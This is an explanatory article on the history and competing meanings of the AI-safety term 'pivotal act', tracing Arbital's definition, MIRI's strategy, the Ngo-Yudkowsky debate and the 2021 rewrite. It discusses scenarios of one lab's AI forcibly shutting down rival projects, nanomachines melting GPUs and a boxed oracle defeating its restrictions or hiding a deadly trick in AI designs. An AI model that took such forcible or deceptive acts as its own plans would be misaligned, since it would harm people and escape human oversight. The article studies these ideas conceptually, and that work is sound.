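# What "pivotal act" means in AI safety: the guarded definition and its later uses

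## The problem the term was made for

"Pivotal act" is a term from the study of risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, set out the idea on the website Arbital in 2015. He used "pivotal" for events large enough to decide, or drastically shift, whether humanity's long-run future goes well. Since November 2021, the definition has covered only the good ones. Many other people use the phrase much more narrowly, to mean one AI developer using its own AI to shut down all the others by force. Some use it for any long delay to AI.

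As a result, two people can argue about whether pivotal acts are a good idea without actually disagreeing. One opposes them because he takes the term to mean an attack on competitors, while the other takes it to mean any outcome that leaves humanity safe, which is hard to oppose. In *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are*, Mayer (2023) complained that people kept telling him how dangerous it would be to let a powerful AI loose on the world, as though the term meant that. By his understanding, an effective global regulator would qualify, and so would eating ten bananas in a minute if that somehow kept anyone from ever deploying a dangerous AI.

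Other readers guessed at the term's meaning. *Pivotal act*, a page of notes on Issa Rice's wiki, begins with what it calls a guess, that a pivotal act is perhaps something that lets a single entity take over the world or keeps others from doing so. It also lists as unresolved whether destroying the world counts, which it did under Arbital's wording before November 2021.

### Institutions and basic concepts

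The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its stated mission is to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact. LessWrong is a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, originally about human rationality and now largely about AI. Arbital's makers imagined it as a successor to Wikipedia. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) explains that they gave up the project in 2017, after Yudkowsky and others had written a good deal there about AI and mathematics, and that the LessWrong team worked with MIRI in 2025 to move the public pages to LessWrong. Most of the dispute over "pivotal act" took place in posts and comments on LessWrong and its sister forums, so the evidence about who meant what comes from informal public arguments in which people corrected one another.

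Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no single agreed definition. Aguirre (2025) describes it as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which rules out even the strongest chess program because it can do only one thing. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Alignment is the problem of getting such systems to do what their builders intend without doing something terrible along the way.

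Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for alignment. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, first published in 2022, he writes that he would accept an AGI that performs one enormous engineering task and has less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. If anyone survives, he counts alignment as solved. He thinks existing techniques are not on course to achieve even this.

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and extinction is the clearest example. The acute risk period is the time during which some group could suddenly cause human extinction, for instance by building an unaligned AGI. The world may look peaceful during this period, but the risk is acute because a single reckless or unlucky project would be enough to cause extinction.

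Training a large AI system takes large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once and are made in factories called fabs. GPUs and fabs often appear in hypothetical examples because someone who wanted to stop AI could find and destroy them. Yudkowsky's stock example is "burn all GPUs", which he says he does not advocate. He also says that every sufficiently powerful act he knows of is outside the Overton window, the range of proposals people can make in public without seeming outrageous.

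A limited AI is a powerful system that carries out bounded tasks for its operators and does not run the world on its own judgement. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) contrasts a "Sovereign", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that makes its own long-term plans, with an AI that pursues short-term goals its users choose. Yudkowsky's toy example is the task of painting all cars pink. The difficulty is building an AI that does this and then leaves the rest of the universe alone, even though it could always make more pink cars.

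A limited AI is attractive because describing one job should be easier than describing everything people value. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes the improvement as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", with enough power left over for a pivotal act. A limited job may also require only limited abilities. In *Limited AGI* (2017), Yudkowsky wanted designers to build a system that never starts looking for dangerous plans, rather than one that looks for them and then has to reject them. He saw at least one serious obstacle. Extra power and resources help with almost any goal, so designers would have to suppress the tendency to acquire them throughout the system. Another drawback is that an AI that does what its operators ask will tempt them for as long as they have it, while a Sovereign tempts people mainly during its construction.

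To illustrate how capable such an AI would have to be, MIRI researchers often use a test described in *What are "pivotal acts"?* on the explainer site AISafety.info. The AI must make two strawberries that are identical at the level of cells, and then stop. The task is unimportant in itself, but an AI that could do it without side effects would be both powerful and obedient, and its builders could plausibly use it for a more important one.

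### The second builder

Suppose Lab A builds an aligned AGI that harms nobody. Lab B is a year behind, with worse methods or less patience, and Lab A's success doesn't change how Lab B's system will behave once somebody switches it on. If an unaligned AGI can kill everyone, humanity is in about as much danger after Lab A's success as it was before.

There will also be other groups like Lab B. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky predicts that two years after the leading group gains the ability to destroy the world, five more groups will have it. He doesn't derive those numbers, but the argument depends only on the trend. As GPUs spread and researchers publish better algorithms, weaker and weaker groups become able to build AGI with a smaller share of the world's computing power.

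Yudkowsky argues that if the leading labs all agreed to hold back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. Nor, in his view, can a lab solve the problem by building something too weak to be dangerous. He points out that a sponge is very safe, but owning one does not keep another lab from destroying the world six months later.

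Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, concluded that in many scenarios Lab A's AI would fail to protect everyone from Lab B's, even if it were both friendly and powerful. Attack may be easier than defence. People may not trust the friendly AI enough to let it act, and it may lack the resources to act at the necessary scale. Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The options he thought might work were all drastic: forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, building an enormous defence system, or handing the defence to friendly AGIs that humans could no longer correct.

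Byrnes reasons from scenarios that nobody can yet check against experience, but the whole problem still depends on the answer to his question. If defence proved easy, many well-equipped defenders could contain Lab B's runaway AI, and the world could withstand an occasional failure. The case for a pivotal act assumes that the world could not withstand even one.

In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) made this problem part of a longer chain of reasoning. It started from a good future and asked, at each step, what would most likely have come before it. A good future requires that nobody rush to lock in a mistaken idea of what "good" is. So humanity needs a stable period to improve its judgement and solve alignment for fully autonomous systems. That period cannot begin until the acute risk period ends, because people who face extinction within decades will make irreversible choices in haste.

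MIRI expected that ending the acute risk period would take new technology, and that AGI would arrive before any other technology that could end it. The best chance therefore seemed to be a limited AI with only the capabilities needed for that task. Its developers would need a long enough lead over their rivals to work on safety, and would need to be able to explain what each part of their system was doing. MIRI knew of no project that met all its conditions.

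Some readers took the list for MIRI's own plan to build AGI. In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen, assuming things turned out well. Others had misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was recommending a bare minimum of safety work. Bensinger replied that developers should work as hard as they can on safety and also limit the system's abilities.

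A reader can reject the steps in this argument about limited AI and still accept that the acute risk period has to end somehow. MIRI itself has changed its approach. According to its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), it has worked since 2023 toward an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It still wrote of "ending the acute risk period", but now as a possible megaproject for humanity. A treaty that held would stop Lab B from ever training its system, without any AI having to act.

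Better-prepared humans are another possibility. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, suggested using AGI to make faithful software copies of human brains, then running thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers. The copies could watch AI projects around the world and step in before a dangerous one went wrong, without destroying property on a mass scale. The plan still needs an AGI at the start, but human minds would do the monitoring and intervening. In the post itself, Critch proposed replacing the single act with a "pivotal process" that spreads the work across many people and institutions. He granted that this requires more coordination but thought it might still be more practical, with less extreme risk-taking.

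### Six meanings

Some writers attach the phrase "pivotal act" to the end of the danger. Others attach it to one particular way of ending it, or to the time gained. Between 2015 and 2026 at least six meanings have been in use:

- Either-sign sense: an event that saves or destroys the world, or greatly changes the odds of either (Arbital's meaning until November 2021).
- Positive sense: an act that settles a win for humanity or drastically raises the probability of one (Arbital's meaning since then).
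- Prevention sense: an act that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, by whatever means.
- Shutdown sense: forcibly stopping all rival AI projects, usually with one's own advanced AI.
- Delay sense: anything that slows AI development substantially, for years or decades.
- Ample-time sense: an act that, whatever else it does, buys plenty of time.

None of these labels is standard. People mostly just say "pivotal act", whichever they mean.

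If governments agreed by treaty to halt all AI training for two years, enforced the halt, and then lifted it, the halt would only just count as a pivotal act in the delay sense. It would not count in the prevention sense, because anyone could build an AI that kills everybody in the third year. It would not count in the shutdown sense either, because nobody forced a rival to stop. It would count in that sense if one company used its AI to impose the same halt on its competitors.

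For the ample-time sense, the answer depends on how long the remaining work takes, so two years would not be ample for someone who thinks it takes ten. One commenter on Raemon (2022), *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, said their favourite pivotal act was a ten-year delay spent solving alignment. The commenter expected alignment to become much easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but not easy enough to solve within the six-month lead that OpenAI seemed to have at the time.

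In the positive sense, whether the two-year halt is pivotal depends on what people do with it. Another commenter on Raemon's post argued that a delay can qualify if it comes with some way of turning the time into a lasting good outcome. On this view, if a plan will succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, six years are enough. The two-year halt is then pivotal if researchers have a sound eighteen-month route to alignment, and probably not if they only hope to find one. In the either-sign sense, the halt is pivotal if it succeeds in this way, but also if it leads to disaster. The treaty would be pivotal, for example, if unused chips piled up during the halt and every lab rushed to train on them the day it ended, making extinction far more likely than before.

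## 2015 to 2021: the definition on Arbital

Yudkowsky originally defined a pivotal event as one that would make a large difference, good or bad, a billion years later. In his board-game metaphor, such an event "upsets the current gameboard" by settling a win or a loss, drastically changing the probability of either, or changing the conditions that would later decide between them. He mainly had in mind the arrival of sufficiently advanced AIs.

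### Origin and early wording

In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raymond Arnold (Raemon on LessWrong) dates the Arbital page to 2015. Arbital's page identifiers, which seem to run in order of creation, fit that date. The front page, created on 30 March 2015, is 3d. The page on limited AI is 6w, the page on "pivotal" is 6y, and a related dialogue about a theorem-proving machine is 70. Yudkowsky probably started the last three at about the same time, some time after the front page.

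The page was then titled "Pivotal event", according to *By Likes*, an archived index of the old Arbital site. The page's one-line summary was a question about which types of AI, if they worked, could drastically change "the nature of the further game". So the term began as a way of comparing AI designs by what would change if they worked. The same index has an entry for a "relevant powerful agent", meaning one that completely changes the course of history, so Yudkowsky seems to have tried more than one term for roughly this idea.

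An undated edit history on LessWrong also supports this. In an early version of the page on limited AI, the hope was that such a system would be easier to make safe and still be "decisive to the larger dilemma of value achievement", Arbital's name for the problem of how life from Earth can realise most of its potential value. In a later version, the AI only has to "perform pivotal acts". It is unclear whether Yudkowsky or MIRI used "pivotal" as a technical term before 2015. However, a character who works at MIRI in the theorem-proving dialogue describes a powerful AI as "in our parlance, a pivotal achievement", which suggests that people there already used the word internally.

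The text now online dates from an edit in November 2021, so it is not always good evidence of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2015. Quotations from before the edit preserve the old opening, the lists of example events, and the passages on limited AI and "advanced agents". These are almost the same as today's versions, except on whether catastrophes count as pivotal. The long explanation of why the term needs guarding, the five worked examples and a metaphor about a deck of cards appear only in the edited text. They are probably old too, since the old opening already described the term as guarded and the dialogue already contained the main argument.

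Even under the old wording, people at MIRI mostly wanted to use the word for good outcomes, and they often had to add a second word to make that clear. One question on the old page was what "pivotal positive accomplishment" a limited AI could be built for. Arbital's page about limited AI describes users looking for goals that are "valuable and pivotal". The word "valuable" would be redundant if pivotal events were good by definition. In the comments below, a reply to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano mentions a design that "does useful pivotal things" without killing its user.

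For several years, few people outside MIRI seem to have noticed the term. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, a LessWrong post introducing the imported articles, attributes their small readership to the failure of the Arbital platform and gives "pivotal act" as an example of an idea that readers misunderstood. Arnold heard people discuss the term only from 2020 onwards, and it caught on quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021.

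MIRI had meanwhile built its strategy around the idea. In its 2017 account of how things might go well, developers would use a limited AI to end the acute risk period. Arbital's definition is broader, because an event can greatly improve humanity's chances, and so be pivotal, while the danger continues.

### What the guard was for

A guarded term is one that somebody expects others to stretch. Yudkowsky had in mind arguments in which a researcher proposes a project because it could help save the world, and critics show that it probably couldn't. The researcher still likes the project, so he falls back on claiming that it might be "relevant" by some roundabout route, which is true of nearly any project.

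Grant money makes the temptation worse. In *Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky imagines a funder who fears that advanced AI will wipe out humanity and offers grants for "AI safety". Nobody knows how to make something smarter than people safe, but many people could write a paper on legal liability when a factory machine crushes a worker, or on how robotic cars will put truck drivers out of work. An applicant who wants to be sure of finishing will choose one of those topics. To justify the grant, he can argue that unemployment slows economic growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and hostility makes an AI arms race harder to avoid.

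Yudkowsky objects that a project with some effect on humanity's long-run future is very different from one that changes the whole situation, though he doesn't claim that any step in this chain is impossible. Truck drivers' jobs are one influence among many on economic growth, which is one influence among many on relations between countries. He calls such arguments bait and switch because they start with an AI that could save or destroy everything, then substitute a project that makes a small contribution alongside many others.

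Yudkowsky thinks that when a very important problem looks neglected, something is often keeping people away from it. In AI alignment, one such barrier is fear of failure. For example, a researcher who tries to describe an AI that can rewrite itself and still provably keep its goals may get nowhere. In his view, if "pivotal" included indirect benefits, researchers could stay with comfortable topics and describe them as efforts to save the world. Funders would then pay for ordinary research that universities would have produced anyway.

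Yudkowsky argues that even if the hard problem is too hard, the paper on robotic cars is not necessarily the next best thing to fund. It deserves the money only if no neglected and workable project would do more for the long-run future. This is reasonable, but it assumes that funders can recognise the better project. He also admits that asking whether something is pivotal is a substitute for calculation. If people had solid estimates of how much each project improves the odds, they could compare those and forget the word, but he thinks they are unlikely to have them.

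These precautions only guard against making the term too broad, and people later made it too narrow by using it to mean shutting down every other AI project. This use involves none of the abuses that worried Yudkowsky, because nobody needs a strained argument to show that such a shutdown would matter.

### Why the theorem-proving oracle fails

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is an unfinished dialogue between two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice wants to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, because it sounds safer than one that acts in the world. Bob replies that an AI that could build its own nanotechnology might protect people from other AIs, at least for a time, and that it is much harder to see how an oracle's answers alone would do that. He says that giving up this possible protection would not be worthwhile if the oracle were only 0.01 percent safer.

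Alice adds restrictions. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link to Earth. She runs the AI inside three layers of simulation, tells it nothing about its hardware, and cuts its answers down to a few bits. Bob keeps finding ways for an AI much smarter than people to cause harm. For instance, even if the AI may only tell its operators which of two policies is better, it could pick the one that makes a hostile AI more likely later.

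In the end Alice proposes that people choose some theorems in advance and have the AI look for proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard set of axioms for mathematics. A separate program checks each proof and outputs a 0 or a 1, and thermite then destroys the checker. The operators learn only whether the AI found a proof and never see the proof itself.

Bob accepts that this might be safe, but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and Bob asks how that is going to save the world. She answers that it would advance mathematics in general, and he complains that she is "contributing one more thingy to a big pool".

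Alice reasonably replies that the machine might take mathematics further than humans could in two hundred years. A contribution that big could transform even a large pool, so Bob's remark about pools isn't enough to answer her. He adds that MIRI's researchers hardly ever know exactly which theorem they need without also knowing whether it is true, because most of their effort goes into thinking of the theorems. He estimates that if they had owned the machine from the start, some areas of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own would be ahead by a week or a month.

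Whether the machine counts as pivotal therefore depends on what was holding alignment research back. It might have counted if researchers had been stuck on a list of precisely stated but unproved theorems. Alice finally proposes letting the AI suggest theorems as well as prove them. That would make it more useful, but Bob worries that it could then hide a deadly trick in the AI designs it suggests.

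Yudkowsky writes in *Pivotal act* that a reader might think of a brilliant use for the oracle tomorrow, and that MIRI would then treat it as a high priority. He asks for a plan that leads directly from the oracle to a safer world.

### Why the uploaded researchers pass

In the example that succeeds, the builders have a limited AI that can design and use molecular nanotechnology but is not allowed to model human minds in much detail. They ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The AI succeeds without simulating whole brains to test the device. The builders then scan fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times the speed of ordinary human thought.

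At that speed, a copy does ten years of thinking in just under nine hours. If Lab B is a year away from switching on a dangerous AI, each copy has 10,000 years of thinking time to help solve alignment first, and together the copies can put in 500,000 years of work. Half a million ordinary researchers could put in as many hours, but they would have only one year to work through a chain of ideas in which each depends on the last.

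Yudkowsky counts the uploading as pivotal because it changes what decides the outcome. Fifty researchers who were racing everyone else at the same speed now have almost unlimited time to check their work, and the best strategy for everyone who wants humanity to survive changes completely. The uploading does not save the world by itself, because the copies might still fail to solve alignment, and it does not stop Lab B or any other project.

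He also contrasts it with the trucking paper. Without the AI there would be no copies, so the AI would not just be adding a few to a world that already had many. He thinks this alone could determine whether the future achieves almost all of its possible value or almost none.

The plan in this example might not work. Arbital lists as an open problem how to explain to an AI what counts as a copy of a brain accurate enough not to be psychotic. The copies might also need experiments on real computers, which would not share the copies' 10,000-fold speedup. But if the plan did work, almost everyone would readily see that the situation had changed.

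### The lists of events

Arbital also sorts a number of shorter examples, paraphrased here under the headings of the edited page:

| Event | Classification |
|---|---|
| An AI with the wrong values takes over the universe | Existential catastrophe |
| A detailed brain scan reveals how the brain computes, and this quickly leads to a brain-like AI with the wrong values | Existential catastrophe |
| Intelligence enhancement makes the best enhanced humans significantly smarter than anyone unenhanced | Potential pivotal act |
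| A limited AI uploads humans and runs them at speeds closer to an AI's | Potential pivotal act |
| A limited AI prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences | Potential pivotal act |
| A limited AI provides nanotechnology that gives its operators a direct route to another act on this list | Potential pivotal act |
| A world government closely monitors dangerous technologies | Borderline |
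| A widely used gene therapy brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 | Borderline |
| Someone cures cancer | Not significant enough |
| Someone proves the Riemann hypothesis | Not significant enough |
| A very expensive treatment adds about 5 IQ points but is unreliable for people who are already very smart | Not significant enough |
| Someone makes a billion dollars on the stock market | Not significant enough |
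| Robotic cars make drivers' skills less valuable, and bad economic policy keeps the drivers from finding other work | Not significant enough |

Before November 2021, both catastrophes were on the list of pivotal events.

Only one of the four potential pivotal acts is about stopping other AIs, and it is broader than the shutdown sense in some ways and milder in others. It covers only hostile superintelligences, so other people could still build friendly ones, and it does not specify force. Yudkowsky adds that, in the nice case, the prevention is temporary and the collateral damage acceptable. Another of the four, human intelligence enhancement, needs no AI.

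Three entries in the table involve raising intelligence, and they give some idea of where Yudkowsky drew the line. Producing people smarter than anyone alive is pivotal. A gene therapy that raises minimum intelligence without producing such people is borderline, and an unreliable gain of five IQ points falls well short. He plausibly expected alignment to need a few people of extraordinary ability more than a cleverer population, though he doesn't give his reasons.

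The world government is a more surprising borderline case. If it could reliably find and stop every dangerous AI project, it would seem to do the same job as the AI that prevents hostile superintelligences. Perhaps Yudkowsky doubted that monitoring would be so reliable. Many people would call the creation of a world government the most important political event in history, so his rating it as borderline shows how high the standard was.

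### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky argues that building voice assistants doesn't prevent anyone from building general AI later. He is replying to people who say general AI isn't a concern because companies will build the voice assistants that customers want. He illustrates his point with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good outcomes and black for bad ones, and every other card is a lesser development. The dealer keeps turning over cards until an ace appears or some other card stops the game.

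The probabilities are easy to work out. Suppose the deck contains *r* red aces and *b* black ones. In a shuffled deck every ace has the same chance of coming first, so

P(win) = *r* / (*r* + *b*).

The formula for the chance of winning doesn't include the number of ordinary cards, so adding a hundred voice assistants and chess programs to the deck makes the game longer without changing that chance. Dealing the cards 1 percent slower or faster doesn't change it either. Slower dealing could help only if somebody used the extra time to replace black aces with red ones, which is the point at issue in later disputes about buying time.

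A deck with one red ace and nine black ones gives a 10 percent chance of winning. A card that swaps the numbers of red and black aces raises the chance to 90 percent, which improves the odds 81-fold, from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1. Yudkowsky calls that card pivotal, even though the game continues and might still end badly. It represents what he hopes the uploaded researchers would achieve.

A card that raises the chance of winning from 50 to 51 percent is "highly desirable, but not pivotal", because it leaves the nature of the game unchanged. It improves the odds by only about 4 percent. But if losing means that everyone dies, the extra percentage point saves about 80 million lives on average in a world of eight billion people, not counting future generations. So Yudkowsky can deny that an action is pivotal and still think someone should take it.

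He does not say how large an improvement has to be. One percentage point is too small and eighty are enough, but a card that raises the chance from 50 to 65 percent might or might not qualify. The opening words of the definition do not settle this, because even one point makes a large difference a billion years later, on average. The stricter requirement comes from the words about settling the game or drastically changing the odds, and people can disagree about what is drastic.

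The deck also contains a joker that permanently prevents anyone from drawing an ace. Yudkowsky classes it as astronomically significant but not necessarily good, because it stops anyone from losing but also from drawing a red ace. By this standard, a permanent end to all superintelligence would matter enormously but might be a mistake.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not a pivotal act under the Arbital definition. Yudkowsky makes the same comment about it as about a cure for cancer: "good for you, but it didn't resolve the alignment problem". To call the proof pivotal, someone would have to argue that better number theory helps mathematics and that better mathematics eventually helps alignment, and the definition's guard excludes that kind of argument. If an AI found the proof, people might still learn something from it about how soon a pivotal act will come.

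### Choosing a job for a limited AI

The definition ruled out weak proposals, and it also had a use in AI design. Yudkowsky wanted to find a pivotal act that an AI could perform while lacking other abilities, so that the AI would be much safer to build. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. Google Maps is safe, and so is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, but neither can do anything pivotal. He jokes that someone will argue that they are pivotal because Google Maps helps researchers get to work faster, or because the rock could smash a hostile superintelligence's casing.

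Most useful jobs, however, require general intelligence. Yudkowsky points out that an AGI has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its designers can't make it brilliant at one and poor at the other. Many jobs also require the AI to understand a great deal about what people value, or it will do something terrible while carrying out its instructions.

The choice of pivotal act therefore affects which dangerous abilities the designers can leave out, and two acts on Yudkowsky's list may require very different AIs. To build a brain scanner, an AI needs to know a great deal about matter, but on his assumptions it does not need to predict what people will think or do. An AI that had to find and stop every hostile project would probably need to understand the people who run those projects, including how they might hide.

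This approach leaves the long-range thinking to humans. In the comments on the Arbital page, Christiano objected that this wastes the AI's abilities and would soon become impractical, because people would have to take part in every medium-term and long-term decision. He preferred an AI that predicts what instructions its user would give and follows those predictions, consulting the user only occasionally. The predictions would sometimes be wrong, but he expected most of the mistakes to be harmless, since even mediocre predictions would reflect that the user doesn't want to die.

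The reply to Christiano was that it is probably much easier to get a cautious AI to make a burrito than to get it to predict correctly what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. A powerful system might also search so many plans that it found one that the user would approve by mistake and that would kill the user. The two sides disagreed about how likely this was, and they had no such system to test. If Christiano was right, builders could give an AI a continuing stream of work instead of staking so much on a single task. Otherwise, they would have to find one bounded job safe enough to give the AI and important enough to change the world's prospects.

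## November 2021: the definition is rewritten

The debate that made "pivotal act" widely known was mainly about how hard alignment would be. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was more hopeful than Yudkowsky. In September 2021, MIRI hosted two long conversations between them on Discord, moderated by MIRI's Nate Soares. MIRI published the lightly edited transcript in November as the first of a series. The following January, the Alignment Newsletter (2022) summarised it as one of its highlights.

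In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Arnold writes that most people seem to have learned the phrase from context without reading the Arbital page. Anyone who started with the transcript of Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussion would have seen it in Yudkowsky's first long answer, about ten minutes in, and nobody defined it there.

### What Ngo and Yudkowsky counted as pivotal

Yudkowsky thought that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many people would have code that would destroy the world if someone turned up its intelligence. One of the first groups would therefore have to use its AGI to prevent this before then. He said that if people could do this without superintelligence, they could do it now, but he knew of no act that would let them.

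A reader who learned the phrase here would reasonably conclude that a pivotal act requires an AGI and must stop everyone else from destroying the world, which is close to the prevention sense. Arbital's definition required neither, as its examples of intelligence enhancement and uploading show.

Yudkowsky's example was self-replicating, molecular-scale machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU. He thought this was powerful enough but a poor choice, because the machines would have to cope with everything they met in the outside world, and their builders would have to get a huge number of details right. He had an easier act in mind, also outside the Overton window, but did not name it. He used the GPU example to give people an idea of how powerful and how politically unacceptable that act would be, and he could tell anyone who was outraged that he didn't plan to melt GPUs.

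Ngo suggested that the pivotal act could instead be using an AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would require an AI so well aligned that its builders should do something easier first. In his view, designing nanotechnology was already lethally dangerous, and an AI that solved alignment would also have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. The uploading example on Arbital avoids these requirements because the AI only builds the scanner, and human minds do the research.

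Ngo wondered whether an AI could be excellent at intellectual problems without having goals in the outside world, with theorem-proving as the clearest case. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system might be much easier to build safely. He said that if someone found a pivotal act that needed only machine-readable proofs, it would immediately become the obvious research to pursue. He imagined aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. Otherwise, he could not see how proofs would save the world, the same difficulty Bob had in the Arbital dialogue.

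Other safe systems had the same drawback. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it hadn't built or run would be less dangerous than one that did its own experiments, but Yudkowsky knew of no pivotal act it could perform. He joked that he could already write a very safe program that outputs a plan for saving the world. It would print "Hey Richard, go save the world!" A plan that works is much harder to find, and he thought the danger came from the thinking needed to find it.

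In the second conversation, Ngo suggested two possible pivotal acts that were political. The first was to monitor every potential AGI project well enough that the United States and China could work on a joint project without each worrying that the other was secretly racing. The second was to produce arguments or demonstrations that would scare world leaders into holding back progress. Yudkowsky replied that strict enough monitoring was politically impossible, and that any monitoring that countries would accept would fail once the know-how spread. He also asked why anyone would need an AI for monitoring if it could work at all. He thought persuading the leaders would require superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst skill to try to align an AI for.

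Both replies are about whether the plans would work and how dangerous they would be. Yudkowsky never objected that persuasion or an international agreement falls outside the meaning of "pivotal act", though he could have if he had meant only forcible shutdown.

Ngo also complained that thinking in terms of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default". He did not develop the point, and he agreed to argue on Yudkowsky's terms for the time being. He had said earlier that he expected people to use AIs of roughly this ability to create great wealth and make scientific advances, in a world that took AGI much more seriously. Such a world might become safer without a single decisive act. Yudkowsky expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that could destroy the world, which leaves little time for gradual improvement. The assumption of doom therefore comes from his forecast,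 and someone who rejects the forecast can still use Arbital's definition. Under that definition, an act that raises humanity's chances from 50 to 90 percent is pivotal even though humanity already had a fair chance.

Readers interpreted the phrase differently. Ngo had called AI-assisted alignment research a pivotal act, but one LessWrong commenter distinguished the two, arguing that some AIs would be capable of superhuman alignment research but not of pivotal acts. Another commenter wrote of a "(good) pivotal act", suggesting that pivotal acts could also be bad.

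### Bensinger's edit

Under Arbital's old wording, a pivotal act could be bad. Rob Bensinger, who did most of the work of turning the chat logs into posts, said this was confusing in a LessWrong comment where he had quoted the page to explain what Yudkowsky meant by "pivotal". In the conversations he had seen, people who used the word were usually asking about good acts, specifically ones that would end the acute risk period.

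Bensinger wanted to change the page for practical reasons. The question "what's the easiest pivotal act?" has a very different answer if destroying the world counts, because that seems far easier than saving it. He also often wanted a short way to say that the first company to build AGI should look for a way to save the world, but "pivotal" technically included ending it. Yudkowsky had proposed "pivotal achievement" for the good acts, but Bensinger hadn't seen many people use it, and it still contained "pivotal", which also applied to the disasters.

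Bensinger rarely needed a word for both kinds of event together. He did find it useful to have a term for an AI powerful enough to cause either, since he expected AGI to bring both abilities at once. But he was content to call such an AI "AGI", or to use Arbital's term "advanced agent".

He didn't say how many people used the term each way, but the transcript supports him. In it, Ngo and Yudkowsky used "pivotal act" only for good acts, two months before anyone changed the page.

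Yudkowsky agreed to the change, and Bensinger edited the page on 16 November 2021. The wordings compare as follows:

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| What the term covers | Events, particularly the development of sufficiently advanced AIs | Actions |
| Effect a billion years later | A large difference | A large positive difference |
| First clause | Decisively settles a win or a loss | Decisively settles a win |
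| Second clause | Drastically changes the probability of a win or a loss | Drastically increases the probability of a win |
| Third clause | Changes the future conditions that determine a win or a loss | None |
| Name for the disasters | Pivotal catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |
| Name for both kinds together | Pivotal event | Astronomically significant event |

The edit cut the half about bad outcomes from each of the first two clauses. It also changed "events" to "actions", which probably matters little, since the edited text of *Pivotal act* calls them "good events" a few sentences later.

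The page gives no reason for dropping the third clause. Perhaps Bensinger left it out because a change in conditions is neither good nor bad in itself, while the term covers only good acts. The idea still appears further down the page, where uploading fifty researchers counts as pivotal partly because it would change "the major determinants of winning".

The missing clause matters only when an act changes what decides the outcome without changing the odds of a good one, which is uncommon. Suppose two governments take over all AGI work from a dozen companies. The outcome now depends on diplomacy instead of commercial competition, but humanity's chance of a good future stays at 40 percent. The takeover is pivotal under the old wording but not under the new summary, unless the governments go on to improve the odds.

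The new vocabulary also fits some bad events poorly. An event that cuts humanity's chances from 60 to 20 percent without killing anyone would clearly have been pivotal under the old second clause. Now it is an existential catastrophe, if anything, because the page defines those as events that make a large negative difference a billion years later. But many people would hesitate to use that term while everyone is alive and might still win.

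With this edit, the people responsible for the term changed its definition to follow usage, without weakening the guard against stretching the term to cover unimportant research. They made the change openly and supplied new names for what they had removed. But the Arbital wording became harder to defend as correct regardless of usage, because the page now cites a shift in usage as the reason for that wording.

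The new definition only partly matches how people used the term. According to Bensinger, they usually meant acts that end the acute risk period, but the definition also covers acts that drastically improve the odds while the danger continues.

### "Indefinitely pending an unlock"

In the same comment thread, someone suggested launching a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on Earth, which would need no AI. Yudkowsky replied that this was not what he called pivotal. He said that a generation later, people would have rebuilt the fabs, or better algorithms would let them build AGI on the old GPUs, so the world would be different but not obviously better. He was already using the word in its positive sense, since the old wording did not require a pivotal event to improve anything.

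A commenter replied that if AI were going to kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year setback would be pivotal because it would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. Such a setback could be pivotal if researchers used the time well.

The commenter also asked whether anything besides solving alignment would count as pivotal, and someone replied that the definition was not limited to that. Bensinger had quoted the Arbital page in the thread, and one reply to the quotation said that destroying the fabs seemed borderline under that definition and that every outcome both pivotal and good depended on solving alignment. Yudkowsky gave the example of nanomachines that melt all the GPU farms and prevent anyone from building new systems with more than one networked GPU. He counted this as pivotal because it would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending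 an unlock", whereas other measures might cause only a brief and costly delay.

The two plans differ in what ends the halt. After a nuclear strike on the fabs, AI development resumes once people rebuild enough of them or find a way to do without them, whether or not anyone has solved alignment. The nanomachines would block it until whoever controls them decides to lift the ban. If the ban holds, researchers have as much time as they need, so the nanomachine example satisfies the ample-time sense as well as the delay sense.

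However, Yudkowsky said this about one example in a comment thread, and the edited Arbital page has no such requirement. The requirement would also conflict with the page's uploading example, which doesn't suspend anything.

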